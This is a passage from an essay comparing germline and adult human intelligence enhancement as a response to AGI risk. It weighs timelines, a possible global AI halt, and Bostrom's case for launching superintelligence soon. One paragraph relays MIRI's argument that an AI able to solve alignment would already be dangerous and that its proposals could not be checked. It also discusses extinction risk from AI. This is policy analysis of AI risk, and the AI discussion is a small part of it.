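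There is also an evolutionary reason for the same worry. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (Benson-Tilsen, 2024) discusses "Algernon's law", the idea that if a simple genetic change made people more intelligent without any drawback, evolution would probably have spread it already. Benson-Tilsen replies that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that burns more energy was a burden when food was scarce, but isn't now.

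Elsewhere in the same comments, he answers doubts about adding up the effects by saying that comparisons between siblings have confirmed scores built from hundreds of variants. He also cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* that finds no visible departure from simple addition within about two standard deviations of the average. He concludes that raising IQ by up to 0.8 standard deviations, or 12 points, would almost certainly work for people near the average. That range includes the gains from today's selection and even from choosing among a hundred embryos, but not gains of 30 to 50 points. According to another commenter's summary of the same paper, rare variants with large effects matter most at the extremes, and today's scores mostly leave those out.

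For the extremes he relies on a more tentative argument, which he describes as unfinished and possibly wrong. He argues that because one-in-a-million geniuses exist, genetic effects must keep adding up to at least that level, unless the geniuses' abilities come mainly from something other than genes. In 2024 he wanted many people seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of 205. Only one person in a trillion would score that high by chance, and only about 120 billion people have ever lived. He now aims for about 175 and doubts that 220 would be safe.

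### Enhancing adults

A method that worked on adults would avoid the 20-year wait. In the 2022 model, an adult treatment invented in 2050 would therefore be as useful as a germline method invented in 2030. If both were invented in the same year, the adult treatment would be 2.8 times as likely to produce benefits before AGI. Adults, unlike embryos, can also consent to the risks.

The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb made this case for brain implants in *We have to Upgrade* (McCaleb, 2023). He expected AGI in three or four years and loss of human control two or three years after that, or about six years from when he wrote. Germline methods are not worth considering for anyone with timelines that short. But six years is also very little time to invent an implant that makes people much more intelligent, and no one has a prototype that does.

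The 2024 overview goes through the candidates:

- Gene editing in the adult brain might raise ability by two or three standard deviations at the very best. Doctors would have to get the editing molecules into a large share of brain cells without damaging the DNA, and many of the relevant genes have finished their work by adulthood.
- Implants that link distant parts of one brain would probably need over a million connections to have a major effect, and those available in 2024 had fewer than 10,000. Linking two people's brains might take only about a hundredth as many connections, but it is less clear that this would make anyone much better at hard problems. In both cases, current electrodes kill more neurons than they record from.
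- Transplants of 100 million or more laboratory-grown neurons would involve dangerous surgery. The new cells might not connect usefully, and scientists can't yet grow neurons of high enough quality.
- Whole brain emulation would allow an enormous increase in speed, but Benson-Tilsen thinks it is harder than germline engineering. Partial success might also teach AI companies how to build AGI.

He thinks any of these would take decades without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Germline methods can draw on genetic and test data from many living people, whereas an adult treatment would start with no data. Each trial might take a year and yield one result, partly because a person with a better brain would need time to learn to use it. Animal tests could show whether a treatment was safe but not whether it made people better at philosophy or mathematics. Still, he says he would probably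 leave germline work to join an adult project of that size.

Most of these points are sound, but they support germline methods less than they seem to. Adult methods may well take decades, but so will germline methods, because the children have to grow up. In the model, an adult method is the better choice if its chance of working by the same date is at least 36% of the germline method's, but nobody knows whether it is.

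### What a long halt would change

Most of the value of faster enhancement depends on slower AI progress. In the 2022 model, suppose governments stop all dangerous AI research today and the 5% yearly risk resumes when the halt ends.

| Length of halt | Plan finishes first, method in 10 years | Plan finishes first, method in 5 years | Benefit of starting sooner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8% | 10% | 2.3 points |
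| 20 years | 23% | 29% | 6.6 points |
| 40 years | 63% | 78% | 15 points |

The halt and the enhancement plan thus make each other more valuable. As the *FAQ* points out, if enhancement is the only long-term solution, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the halt by a year.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want both a long global ban on advanced AI development and smarter humans. In the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that humanity needs another way out because they don't think monitoring the ban can work forever. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they argue against relying on AI to solve alignment, because an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and people couldn't check whether its proposals were safe. They hope only that smarter people could help find a way out while the ban lasts. They don't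 expect those people to compete with superintelligence, which they call a "doomed" project in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* Yudkowsky may not be counting on embryos, though. A commenter on the *FAQ* recalls an interview in which he favoured gene therapy for adult volunteers because babies take too long to grow up.

Nick Bostrom, who helped start this debate with his 2014 paper on embryo selection, now argues that long pauses usually cost too much. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks that safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises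 average life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97%. Waiting still makes sense while safety research is reducing the risk quickly, but in most of his scenarios the best delay is a few months to a few years. A pause of that length would end before a child selected today finished primary school. At the present death rate, about 2.5 billion people would die during a 40-year halt.

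Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he notes his earlier finding that very long delays can be best if future generations count too. Most advocates of enhancement do count them, which explains much of the disagreement. His conclusion also depends on safety research making steady progress with the people it has. If the risk starts extremely high and research barely reduces it, the best choice in his model is never to launch, and Benson-Tilsen believes we are in roughly that situation.

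A halt could also go wrong in ways the table doesn't cover. Bostrom's list of risks includes AI work moving to secret or military programmes, and governments building an oppressive system to enforce the ban. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the halt, so that AI advanced explosively afterwards. A 40-year halt would have to survive about ten American presidential terms, and any large breach would end the advantage the halt gave to enhancement.

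### Would abler people build AGI sooner?

MIRI had this worry in 2013, and Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists many ways it could come true. He divides AI research into "Red" work, which scales up existing ideas in large data centres, and "Blue" work, which looks for new ones. Blue research depends most on rare insight, so a supply of brilliant people would speed it up most. It would also be the hardest for governments to stop, because someone can do it on an ordinary computer. Enhancement would help less with persuading politicians and negotiating treaties, which depend more on time and patience.

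Alignment may also benefit less from higher intelligence than AI capabilities would. MIRI noted that alignment work is harder to divide among many researchers. Alignment researchers also get poorer feedback than capabilities researchers, who can see immediately whether an idea works, and each may have to understand a long series of earlier failures before contributing anything. The best-paid jobs are also at companies trying to build AGI. And if people become more intelligent without becoming wiser, they could gain power without the judgment to use it well.

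High intelligence by itself evidently doesn't lead many people to work on the dangers of AI. One commenter estimated that 11 million people have an IQ above 145, almost none of whom work on the problem. Later estimates in the same discussion ranged from 1 million to 7.5 million, but the conclusion is the same for any of these numbers.

Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, answers with a "reversal test." Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would lower the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest, so more intelligence is probably safer. A good reply, which he later lists himself, is that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change in either direction could be worse than none.

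His better argument is that extra intelligence should help people make AGI safe more than it helps them build it. A developer can fail to build AGI many times and learn from each attempt, but may get only one chance to build it safely, and careful theory matters more when one can't learn by trial and error. He also hopes that more intelligent research leaders would recognise the danger and stop. Recent history gives little support for that. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies have built far more powerful systems since.

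The long wait for selected children to grow up limits the harm from embryo selection as well as the benefit. If AGI arrives before 2050, they will have had almost no part in building it. They could bring it closer only if it still hasn't been built when they grow up, either because it needs ideas that nobody has had or because governments have banned it. They might supply the missing ideas, or they might break the ban or help to keep it. Their values and the jobs available to them would then matter at least as much as their test scores.
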